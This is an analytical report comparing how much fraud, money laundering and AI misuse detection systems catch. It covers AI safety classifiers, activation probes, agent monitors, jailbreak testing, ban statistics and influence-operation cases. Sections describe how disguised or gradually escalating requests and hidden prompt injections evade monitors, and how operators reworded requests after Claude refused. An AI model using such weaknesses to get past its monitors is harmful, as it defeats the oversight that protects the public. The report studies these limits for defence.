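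UK Finance's member firms count both the prevented and the lost amounts, using agreed definitions. UK Finance describes prevented fraud only as fraud that firms stopped without a loss. It checks the numbers for errors and implausible changes, but it has a clear interest in showing that banks do their part, since it campaigns for technology and telecoms companies to pay more of the cost of fraud.

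Fraud losses are easier to count than prevented fraud, because a bank knows the value of a payment it blocked but may have to guess whether the payment was fraudulent. If a fifth of the prevented total were genuine purchases, the true share of fraud stopped would be 66 percent.

Repeated attempts could distort the figure more. Suppose a thief with stolen card details tries to buy a £500 phone from four shops, and the bank declines the first three purchases but approves the fourth. If the bank counts every attempt, it has prevented £1,500 of fraud and lost £500. That means it stopped 75 percent of the attempted fraud by value, even though the thief got the phone. UK Finance does not explain how firms count repeated attempts.

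The catch rate may also be lower by number of payments than by value. UK Finance counts cases only when someone lost money, so its figures can't be used to calculate a catch rate by number. But criminals have been moving toward smaller thefts. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. In 2025, the number of unauthorized fraud cases rose 11 percent to a record 3.8 million, while losses fell 5 percent. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with reducing the average loss. Criminals get around these checks by tricking people into revealing the codes.

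### Scams in which the victim makes the payment

In an authorized push payment scam, the victim sends the money, for example to a fake investment fund. British victims lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, 19 percent more than in 2024. UK Finance gives no total for the scams that banks prevented, so the catch rate is unknown. If banks prevented none of these scams, they stopped 57 percent of all payment fraud, counting both authorized and unauthorized losses. The true share should be higher, if the other figures are right, because banks do stop some scams.

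The Banking Protocol, one program with published results, trains bank branch staff to recognize customers who may be victims and to call the police. In April 2025, for example, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. An employee called the police, who arrested the roofers in their van outside. The program prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025. But it depends on customers speaking to staff in person, and victims made almost 80 percent of scam payments through mobile banking.

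Scams are hard to detect because the account holder makes the payment and passes every identity check. According to UK Finance, victims of investment scams often ignore a bank's warnings because they trust the person they are paying. The first payments may also be small enough to look normal. Romance scams averaged almost ten payments each.

Banks have more information to check when a criminal redirects a payment meant for somebody else, such as a house buyer's deposit meant for a solicitor, because they can compare the name the customer entered with the name on the account. Losses from these scams fell 13 percent in 2025, to £139 million, while losses from scams in which the victim meant to pay the criminal rose 35 percent, to £437 million. Better name checks may explain part of the difference. UK Finance also credits public information campaigns for the fall in scams by people posing as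 bank staff or police.

### Why European fraud rates are not catch rates

According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17 percent more than in 2023. Fraud made up 0.033 percent of card payments by value and 0.001 percent of credit transfers, which are payments from one bank account to another.

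Like Meta's prevalence metric, these fraud rates measure what remains after enforcement. A fraud rate of 0.033 percent could mean that the attempted rate was 0.33 percent and banks stopped 90 percent of it, or that the attempted rate was 0.047 percent and banks stopped 30 percent. The EBA's *Guidelines on reporting requirements for fraud data under Article 96(6) PSD2* (2018) exclude blocked fraudulent payments from the data that payment companies report, so the share stopped cannot be calculated from the European figures.

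The European data suggest that security checks greatly reduce fraud. The fraud rate for card payments to recipients outside the area, where the law may not require a strong identity check, was 17 times as high as for domestic payments. Payments abroad may also be riskier for other reasons. But if strong checks discourage thieves from trying, they prevent some fraud that banks' figures for prevented fraud don't include.

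In Europe, too, criminals increasingly persuade victims to make the payment themselves. Such cases rose from 65 percent of fraudulent credit transfers by value in 2023 to 74 percent in 2024. The problem may still be growing, since the value of payment fraud in Ireland rose another 27 percent in 2025, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026).

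### Chargebacks and other delayed labels

A bank often learns of a missed fraud from its customer. A cardholder sees an unfamiliar purchase on a statement and disputes it, and the bank may reverse the payment in a chargeback. The bank learns from the dispute, days or weeks later, that it should have blocked the payment. It can then count the miss and use it as a labeled example to train its fraud detector.

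Cardholders have a good reason to report fraud, since they usually get their money back. Victims of unauthorized fraud receive a full refund in more than 98 percent of cases, according to UK Finance findings reported by FF News. The confirmed misses should therefore be close to the total. Even if customers overlooked a tenth of the stolen money, the share stopped in 2025 would fall only from 70 to 68 percent.

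Delayed fraud labels are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Customers may not notice a small charge, and some dispute purchases they made themselves. Victims of romance and investment scams can take years to realize what happened, so the 2025 losses include some from scams that began earlier, and the total for scams under way in 2025 is still incomplete. The EBA expects companies to correct their earlier figures as they discover more fraud, going back at least a year. Blocked payments are harder to label, because a payment that never happened can't lead to a chargeback. A bank can find out whether such payments are fraudulent only by other means, such as asking the customer or letting a few randomly chosen suspicious payments through.

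### Money laundering

Criminals launder money to make it look legitimate, for example by passing it through bank accounts or buying property. The usual estimate of how much authorities catch comes from an October 2011 announcement by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reproduced in the blog post *$1.6 Trillion money laundered or 2.7% of global GDP in 2009* (2023). UNODC estimated that criminals may have laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities were seizing and freezing less than 1 percent of illicit financial flows.

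The estimate is 15 years old and was always uncertain, because nobody has a list of all laundered money. Official national estimates came much later. The UN adopted its indicator for illicit financial flows in 2017. UNCTAD's *First-ever official data on illicit financial flows now available* lists the first nine countries to produce official estimates, including Mexico, Peru and Nepal. National data were still limited worldwide when UNODC published a set of these estimates in *Illicit financial flows related to cross-border drug trafficking*.

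Data on seizures are also poor. A speaker at a 2023 UN meeting on drug policy said the reporting of frozen and confiscated assets was "still rather low" (CND Blog, *CND thematic discussions session 4*, 2023). If countries fail to report some seizures, the true share seized is higher than the reported share.

Still, the share is probably very low. One percent of $1.6 trillion is $16 billion. The International Monetary Fund had earlier estimated money laundering at 2 to 5 percent of the world economy, or roughly $1.2 to $3 trillion in 2009. Seizures of $16 billion would be about 1.4 percent of the low figure and 0.5 percent of the high one. The true share would be 10 percent only if authorities had seized ten times as much as UNODC thought, or criminals had laundered a tenth as much.

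UNODC still uses the figure in *Economic and Financial Crime*, where it puts confiscations at less than 1 percent of organized crime's proceeds. This measure is slightly different, because confiscation is permanent, while a court can later release money it has frozen.

Neither measure shows how often banks detect laundering. A bank may recognize a suspicious transfer and report it, but the police may not have time to investigate, or the money may already be abroad. The UN figure covers the whole process from detection to seizure, so comparing it directly with the 70 percent for British payment fraud exaggerates the difference between the two detection systems.

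### Five features that explain the spread

Five features help explain why some kinds of abuse are much easier to catch than others. Payment scams have their own column in the table because they differ greatly from card fraud. The percentages come from the sources above, and the other entries are judgments based on the same evidence.

| | Spam | Unauthorized card fraud | Payment scams | Money laundering |
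|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share caught | 99.4–99.99% by nine tested products; over 99.9% claimed by Google | 69% by value, reported by UK firms | Unknown | Under 1% seized, UN estimate from 2011 |
| Does a victim later report it? | Often, with one click | Usually, to get a refund | Often, but sometimes years later | Rarely |
| Do attacks repeat? | Yes, in nearly identical copies | Often, with the same card or method | The stories repeat, but the payments vary | The methods repeat, but the transactions vary |
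| Does one event show the intent? | Usually | Sometimes, if the purchase is unusual | Rarely | Rarely |
| Who bears the loss? | Recipients, and providers that lose annoyed users | Mostly banks in the UK | Victims and banks in the UK; mostly customers in Europe | The public, rather than the bank handling the money |
| How fast do attackers adapt? | Within a day | Quickly | Quickly | Probably quickly, since they have many channels |

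Comparisons within a field are better evidence than comparisons between fields, because more conditions stay the same. A spam filter that blocks a million copies of an advertisement may miss a single email from a hijacked account, which suggests that repetition and sender reputation matter a great deal. A bank may stop a thief who uses a customer's card in an unusual way but allow the same customer to send her savings to a fake investment fund, because that payment looks like an ordinary decision by the account holder.

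More context can make intent clearer. Two-thirds of British payment scams begin online, where the bank cannot see the advertisement or conversation that persuaded the victim. In a trial in which UK Finance shared intelligence with a major online platform, detection of fraudulent advertisements improved by 30 percent. Money launderers exploit the same lack of context by dividing their activity among banks, countries and types of property.

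Victims' reports reveal individual cases that a detection system missed and provide examples for training it. Money laundering, like AI misuse, produces few such reports, because the bank's customer is often the launderer and the victims of the original crime cannot see where the money went.

The evidence is mixed on whether companies catch more fraud when they have to pay for their misses. British banks refund nearly all victims of unauthorized fraud. In Europe, customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, compared with 38 percent for cards. Yet the fraud rate was much lower for credit transfers, partly because banks apply strong identity checks to them more often. In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse many scam victims, and scam losses rose 19 percent the following year. UK Finance concludes that reimbursement does not stop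 fraud, but its members pay for the refunds, some of the scams recorded in 2025 began before the new rule, and one year of data is too little to settle the question.

A detector can maintain a high catch rate even when attackers adapt quickly. Google reports that 63 percent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, yet it claims to stop more than 99.9 percent of threats. Attackers who change a file often leave other clues intact, such as a link or the sending server. They gain more by changing whatever the detector depends on. Card thieves did this when they began persuading people to hand over their passcodes, since a correct passcode normally shows that the real cardholder is paying.

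## How much misuse do AI classifiers catch in tests?

In tests published in 2026, good classifiers caught from about 60 percent to nearly all of the harmful examples, depending on the kind of misuse and how the attacker presented it. AI misuse produces few victim reports, so these tests are the main public evidence on catch rates. The tests probably overstate how much real misuse providers catch, largely because most allow far more false alarms than a provider with millions of users could.

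### How the detectors work

A misuse classifier is often a separate language model that reads the user's request, the main model's response, or both. Checking the request lets the provider act before the model answers, but the request may be ambiguous. Checking the response shows what the user would receive. An exchange classifier reads the two together, which helps when a response looks harmless on its own.

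A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Since the model already produces these, running a probe adds almost no computation. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

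Providers can use a probe for the first check and a language model for the second. Google DeepMind tested this with a probe that decided the clear cases and passed the other 8 percent to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

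Other monitors check a whole conversation, or the work of an AI agent that carries out tasks with tools such as email. Because they can assess each message together with earlier ones, they may catch a user who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests.

### Requests are harder to judge than responses

The AI company Reflection has released an open classifier that scores requests and responses for 14 kinds of harm. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the classifier on 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses, all in English, with the threshold set so that it flagged at most 5 percent of the harmless items.

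| Kind of harm | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 81.5% | 87.6% |
| Chemical weapons | 61.1% | 91.7% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 76.6% | 95.8% |
| Cyber offense | 76.3% | 97.3% |
| Fraud | 87.5% | 100% |
| Other illegal activities | 76.4% | 90.0% |
| Privacy | 86.6% | 95.4% |
| Violence | 77.1% | 86.2% |
| Self-harm | 75.3% | 93.2% |
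| Hate and harassment | 85.0% | 94.9% |
| Coercive control and grooming | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 73.3% | 94.9% |
| Sex crimes | 73.6% | 95.2% |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 98.1% |
| All | 78.6% | 93.2% |

Each percentage for a single kind of harm is based on 48 to 157 examples, so differences of a few points between rows may be due to chance. The gap between requests and responses is more reliable because it appears in every row. It is largest for chemical weapons, probably because a student and a poisoner can ask similar questions about chemistry, while a detailed answer is easier to recognize as dangerous.

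The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of model. When the classifier is allowed to flag 10 percent of harmless items, it catches 88.6 percent of harmful requests, ten points more than when the limit is 5 percent. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted with the same rules, lowering the limit from 10 to 5 percent cuts the catch rate from 87.3 to 46.6 percent. Models that reason before giving a verdict tend to give near-certain scores, close to 0 or 1, so a slightly stricter threshold discards many correct verdicts along with the false alarms.

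### Probes for cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that another Reflection team trained on more than a million labeled passages, mostly from long sessions with AI agents. The probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages in new sessions, at a threshold that flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a large language model that read the same passages as text, caught 72.7 percent.

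The probe did worse on single requests, which differ from the long sessions that made up most of its training data. It caught 78.7 percent of 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of 750 harmless ones. At a stricter threshold, it caught 67.6 percent and wrongly flagged 2 percent.

The researchers also replayed attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27 percent of Shade's attempts succeeded. The probe flagged about 93 percent of those successful attacks by the end of the model's response, which left a success rate of 0.56 percent. Shade tried to elicit 88 harmful behaviors and succeeded at least once for 77 of them. The probe still missed at least one success for 16 of those 77, so an attacker who wants help with one of those 16 and keeps trying may get it. Shade received no feedback from the probe, so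 the test did not measure how the probe would perform against an attacker who was trying to avoid it.

Google DeepMind's results vary even more with the type of attack. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that read only the user's side of the conversation and compared them with prompted language models. The table shows results for the probe they selected for further experiments.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
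|---|---|---|
| **Attacks caught** | | |
| Short requests | 91% | 91% |
| Requests within very long prompts | 97% | 94% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 74% | 86% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 98% | 91% |
| Requests that another model had disguised | 58% | 79% |
| **Harmless items wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
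| Short cybersecurity questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer cybersecurity conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |

A provider that tested this probe only on short requests and known jailbreaks would conclude that it catches more than 90 percent of attacks. Simpler probes can do much worse. One that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of those in very long prompts, where a few harmful sentences had little effect on the average. Google used the findings to build probes that it has since deployed in Gemini, and the catch rates of those probes may differ from those in the table.

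### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025 to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier read the request and another read only the response. The system refused 0.38 percent of real queries and increased computing costs by 23 percent. Later tests found attacks that exploited the separation between the two classifiers.

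In the replacement that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores. Anthropic ran it in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal.

Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack the new system. They spent roughly 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would work on all eight of the test's weapons questions. None found one, though one attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. These results are good evidence that a broadly useful jailbreak is hard to find. But the system may have missed more than one attempt, because the count excludes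 attacks that got answers to only a few questions, and a few answers may be enough for an attacker. Expert testers outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version of the system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring a catch rate. The researchers ran a probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, using a threshold that flagged 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded. An attack can also fail because the model's answer is too vague to be useful, so the probe's catch rate for harmful answers may be below 98.6 percent.

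Anthropic accepts more false positives on its Fable models, as described earlier for cybersecurity. It also expected many in biology when it launched Fable 5, and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic says they are still more likely to trigger than those on its Opus 5 model. All else being equal, classifiers that trigger more easily should catch a larger share of misuse.

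A classifier's intended scope also matters, as it did with Meta's scam rules. Anthropic intends Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block all requests for ransomware, for example, but they don't cover scams that involve no malware or other hacking.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, contain many test scores that are easily mistaken for classifier catch rates. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports how often the model itself responds safely to difficult requests and jailbreaks. OpenAI ran these tests without its production classifiers and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It built one test set around cases that its existing models handled poorly.

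OpenAI also reported that its monitor for ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 product that could carry out tasks online, scored 84 percent on one test set, according to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, thought sophisticated users might well get past the safeguards more often than the tests suggested.

OpenAI also tested its open safeguard models and an internal "safety reasoner" on two public sets of examples. All of them scored about 79 to 83 percent on F1, which combines precision and the catch rate. The same F1 score can come from different catch rates. A score of 83 percent could mean that a classifier catches 83 percent of violations with 83 percent precision, or 75 percent of violations with 93 percent precision. OpenAI notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform these models.

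### Catching misuse in time

Most tests count a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation as a catch, even if it comes after the harm. A late flag can help the provider ban the user or warn the victims, but it doesn't prevent that harm. For example, if an agent has already emailed stolen passwords to a criminal, the provider can't get them back.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a test that takes timing into account. The Oxford researchers created about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work and marked a "harm window" in the harmful ones, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor gets credit if its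 first flag falls between those two messages.

The table shows results for attacks in which the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps. All the monitors used the language model Gemma 4 and could flag at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, without context | 78% | 33% |
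| The overall intent of the conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotes extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The timed scores are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they chose the thresholds on separate transcripts, the timed scores fell by about 12 points on average.

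The monitors lost nearly all of this credit for flagging too early. Pramod and colleagues count early flags as failures because the monitors often reacted to preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and stopping an agent then could disrupt legitimate work. But a provider that acts on an early flag still prevents the harm, so the first column is closer to the useful catch rate for a provider that mainly wants to stop misuse. The second column measures how often the monitor recognized the harmful act itself.

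The monitors also had trouble telling whether the agent was cooperating. The researchers made versions of the transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the language models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these versions. Such flags could help a provider find people who attempt misuse, but they would inflate its count of harm prevented.

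A monitor that works against one threat may not work against another. In a second set of transcripts, an outsider hides malicious instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor that judged overall intent could barely distinguish these attacks from harmless transcripts, and no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63 percent. The monitor that judged the agent's latest action flagged 99.7 percent of the attacks, and its first flag was in time for 95 percent.

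### Why catch rates in the field are probably lower

Test examples tend to resemble one another more than real misuse does. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms on platforms with young users. Its task is similar to that of an AI provider's misuse classifier. The software company ImproveIT Solutions paid for the study. In English, the service caught 85 to 94 percent of harmful messages, depending on the category, and wrongly flagged 0 to 4 percent of harmless ones. Models from Anthropic and Google wrote nearly all of these messages. On messages written by a third company's model, the service caught only 19 of 28 harmful ones, or 68 percent. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that a detector can do much worse on unfamiliar writing.

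The service also caught 95 percent of messages from perpetrators but only 64 percent of reports by third parties about harm in progress. Tuzhykov sent these reports without using the service's settings for them, so a platform that used those settings might get better results.

Researchers often remove unclear examples, which makes a test easier. Alfano and colleagues left out passages that their labeling system could not clearly classify as harmful or harmless, and Tuzhykov excluded 22 ambiguous messages. A provider has to decide about such cases too. Alfano and colleagues also found that data from real deployments was harder for their probe than their synthetic sessions. Tests built from known failures, such as OpenAI's, can instead make a system look worse than it is on ordinary traffic.

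Real attackers can also adapt. Google's selected probe caught 91 percent of plain requests and 58 percent of disguised ones, and the disguises came from a single rewrite without feedback from the probe. Someone who can see which requests fail and try again may do better. Anthropic's paid testers did adapt to its system, so their limited success is more informative than a replay of old attacks. But many people who misuse AI probably make little effort to hide it, and the catch rate for plain requests is a better estimate of how often they would be caught.

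There is little evidence on how well classifiers work in languages other than English. Reflection tested its content classifier only in English. Ukrainian is still a beta language in Tuteliq Detect, but in Tuzhykov's test the classifier caught 93 percent of harmful messages in Ukrainian and 89 percent of those in English. It also caught at least 95 percent in each of the mixed-language groups, such as Surzhyk, a blend of Ukrainian and Russian. These results are encouraging, but Facebook's 0.23 percent estimate for hate speech in Afghanistan suggests that detection can be far worse where a company has invested little in the local languages.

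The largest gap between tests and practice may come from the threshold at which a classifier flags a conversation. Because misuse is rare, a provider can tolerate only a low false-positive rate. Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05 percent of real queries, including any actual misuse, so their false-positive rate was at most about a hundredth of the 5 percent common in tests.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a classifier's scores for harmless and harmful items form two bell curves of equal width, with centers d standard deviations apart. Then

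catch rate = Φ(d − Φ⁻¹(1 − f)),

where f is the false-positive rate and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Iris Content Guard's results at the 5 percent limit imply that d is about 2.4 for requests and 3.1 for responses. The formula then predicts catch rates of 88 and 97 percent at the 10 percent limit, close to the measured values. The last two rows of the table extend the calculation to stricter thresholds.

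| False-positive rate on the test set | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.6% | 97.5% | Measured |
| 5% | 78.6% | 93.2% | Measured |
| 0.5% | about 45% | about 71% | Inferred |
| 0.05% | about 20% | about 44% | Inferred |

The 0.05 percent row is probably too pessimistic for a provider that flags 0.05 percent of its traffic, because the harmless examples in tests are often chosen to resemble misuse. Google's selected probe flagged 6.7 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions but 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts. Reflection's probe flagged 5.4 percent of the harmless sessions in its main test but 0.56 percent of a separate set of ordinary coding sessions. If the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic is about a tenth of the rate on a test set, the 0.5 percent row is the better guide. By this estimate, a classifier that catches 79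 percent of harmful requests in a test would catch a little under half of similar requests in actual use.

The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curves' tails, which few tests measure. For Reflection's cyber probe, the same method predicts that the stricter threshold would catch 63 percent of the single requests, and it actually caught 68 percent. Strict thresholds may also reduce the catch rate much less for classifiers that cover a narrow subject, since few ordinary conversations are about anything related to nerve agents or enriched uranium. Anthropic's probe let only about 1.4 percent of recorded weapons attacks succeed while flagging 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. Fraud and hacking are harder to separate from everyday email and programming, so strict thresholds probably reduce the catch rate more for those subjects.

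## What do AI providers' ban counts and known misses show?

Ban counts and case histories come from real misuse rather than test examples that researchers chose, but they include only the misuse that somebody found. Anthropic's count of banned accounts has grown tenfold since late 2024, and the company does not explain why on its transparency pages. Its case reports include operations that continued for weeks or months before a ban, so some misuse does get past the safeguards for a while, but the reports don't show how much.

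### Eight times as many bans in half a year

Anthropic updates its enforcement figures twice a year. The table combines figures from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
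| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

The July 2026 edition does not break down bans by type of violation. The two 2025 editions mention only bans for breaking the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules against misuse. Since January 2026, the description has also included the terms of service and the rules on where people may use Claude. This broader wording cannot explain the jump, because it already applied to the second half of 2025, when Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts. Anthropic may still have begun enforcing the regional rules more strictly in 2026. User growth would also raise the count, but it could explain the whole jump only if Claude's user base had grown about eightfold in half a year.

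Mass-created accounts are a more likely cause. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Those accounts are only 0.2 percent of the 11.4 million. But the companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

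If a reseller of this size had to replace all its accounts every week, it would go through 520,000 in six months, and 19 such resellers would explain the 10 million additional bans. The ban count would then mostly measure how quickly resellers can open accounts. By February 2026, Anthropic had also built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts, which would make it easier to ban thousands at a time.

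However, the number of appeals per ban barely changed. It should have dropped if fake accounts made up most of the additional bans, because someone with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal. Either resellers do appeal, perhaps automatically, or many of the additional bans affected ordinary users.

The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled. Anthropic may have become more lenient in judging appeals, or a larger share of its bans may have been mistaken. Lowering the threshold for a ban would probably lead to more mistakes, and it would also raise the catch rate. The appeals are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic caught a larger share of some violations in 2026.

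Appeal outcomes also give a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4 percent of the total, but the true share is probably higher because some wrongly banned people never appeal. If people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans, or 11 percent, were mistakes. The true share is probably lower than 11 percent, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. These figures also depend on the judgment of Anthropic's own reviewers.

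### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Anthropic's detection is easiest to understand for child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organization that collects such reports from online services. Anthropic divides them by how it found the material:

| Method or subject | Reports | Share of total |
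|---|---|---|
| Match with a known image or other file | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new material | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1% |
| Not accounted for | 254 | 2% |

The last row is Anthropic's total minus the categories it lists, which add up to 14,825. The company does not explain the difference.

Matching probably catches a very high share of files already in the databases of known material. But Anthropic runs this check only on its own products, so it may not cover Claude on other companies' services. Matching also can't find new images. The classifier is meant to find those, but its 2,018 reports don't show how much new material it missed.

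The 193 other reports are even harder to interpret. No database of known examples exists for conversations in which an adult asks for help grooming a child. The small number of reports could mean that such conversations are rare or that Anthropic seldom recognizes them.

Anthropic's earlier totals were 421 items in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half of 2025. Those totals are for pieces of content, while the latest is for reports, each of which may contain several pieces. Anthropic first mentioned classifiers in the edition with the 5,005 items, so they may have contributed to that increase. Classifiers cannot explain most of the growth since early 2025, because matching alone produced 12,614 reports in 2026. More users, more uploads or a larger database could all have contributed.

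### The limited scope of Anthropic's EU report

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and uses the common format in which the EU asks for recall. It covers only the features of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, that fall under the Digital Services Act. The figures include automated detection and web addresses that the company's search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction. Anthropic notes that the format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

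This scope excludes much of the misuse that worries AI companies most. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. About 80 percent had misused Claude Code, which lets Claude write and run software. A recall figure for Claude.ai's regulated features would therefore be a poor measure of how well Anthropic detects hackers.

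### Who found nine influence operations

Case histories contain details that the counts lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Nine of the cases are influence operations, in which people spread political messages while hiding who is behind them. The table gives Anthropic's account of how it found each operation and what the operators had produced.

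| Operation | How Anthropic found it | What the operators had produced |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Daily broadcasts and forged government documents |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Posts in batches of 50, made to look spontaneous |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Internal detection | About 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site |
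| Russian state media | Internal detection | Articles and at least one item that went on air |
| Fake news network run by a French advertising agency | Investigation of operations in the region | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 sites |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | Internal investigation | Campaign plans and posts on Iranian channels |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories |
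| Iranian opposition group | Internal investigation | Live chats in a real activist's name |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Internal investigation | About 300 fake influencer accounts and files on 18 members of the European Parliament |

Anthropic found two of the nine through outside tips. One came from OpenAI, about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after an earlier removal. Anthropic then looked for similar activity and found an account using Claude to produce Kenyan political posts. The other tip came from researchers who had been studying Russian influence in the Central African Republic. Without them, Anthropic might have found the radio operation there later or not at all.

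Anthropic attributes only two cases to "internal detections" and the other five to some form of investigation. An investigation can begin with an automatic flag, so the difference may be smaller than it appears. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the company's intelligence team as a safety net for harms that its standard detection had not caught. The classifiers therefore probably missed some of the cases that investigators found.

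Anthropic's cases only partly support its argument that it can often stop an influence operation early because it sees people planning campaigns and writing posts before a social media company sees the results. Anthropic rated the reach of eight operations on a six-point scale, where 1 means the content stayed within a single community on a single platform. One operation scored 1, three scored 2, three scored 3 and the radio campaign scored 4, so in most cases the operators had spread material across several platforms.

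Most of the content attracted few real readers, but early detection may not be the reason, because the French agency's network drew little attention even after publishing nearly 9,000 articles. Anthropic is inconsistent about how much the campaign linked to the Emirates achieved. In its summary, it mentions testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case history, the company says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its audience.

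Refusals did not always stop these users. The man running the radio campaign asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operator of the election platform aimed at Malaysia, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, negotiated milder wording after Claude recognized a document as political defamation. Each refusal prevented a particular harm or at least made it harder to carry out. The refusals could also have alerted Anthropic to the accounts, but the company does not say whether they did.

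### How long misuse continued

Anthropic gives few exact dates for when misuse began or when it banned the accounts. But it stopped every case in its September report between December 2025 and August 2026, so a dated event within a case can sometimes set a limit on how long the misuse lasted. The first three rows of the table give limits inferred this way, and the last two give Anthropic's own durations.

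| Case | Dated event or period | Time before Anthropic stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| French agency's network | Sites published nearly identical articles on September 11, 2025 | At least 11 weeks after that date |
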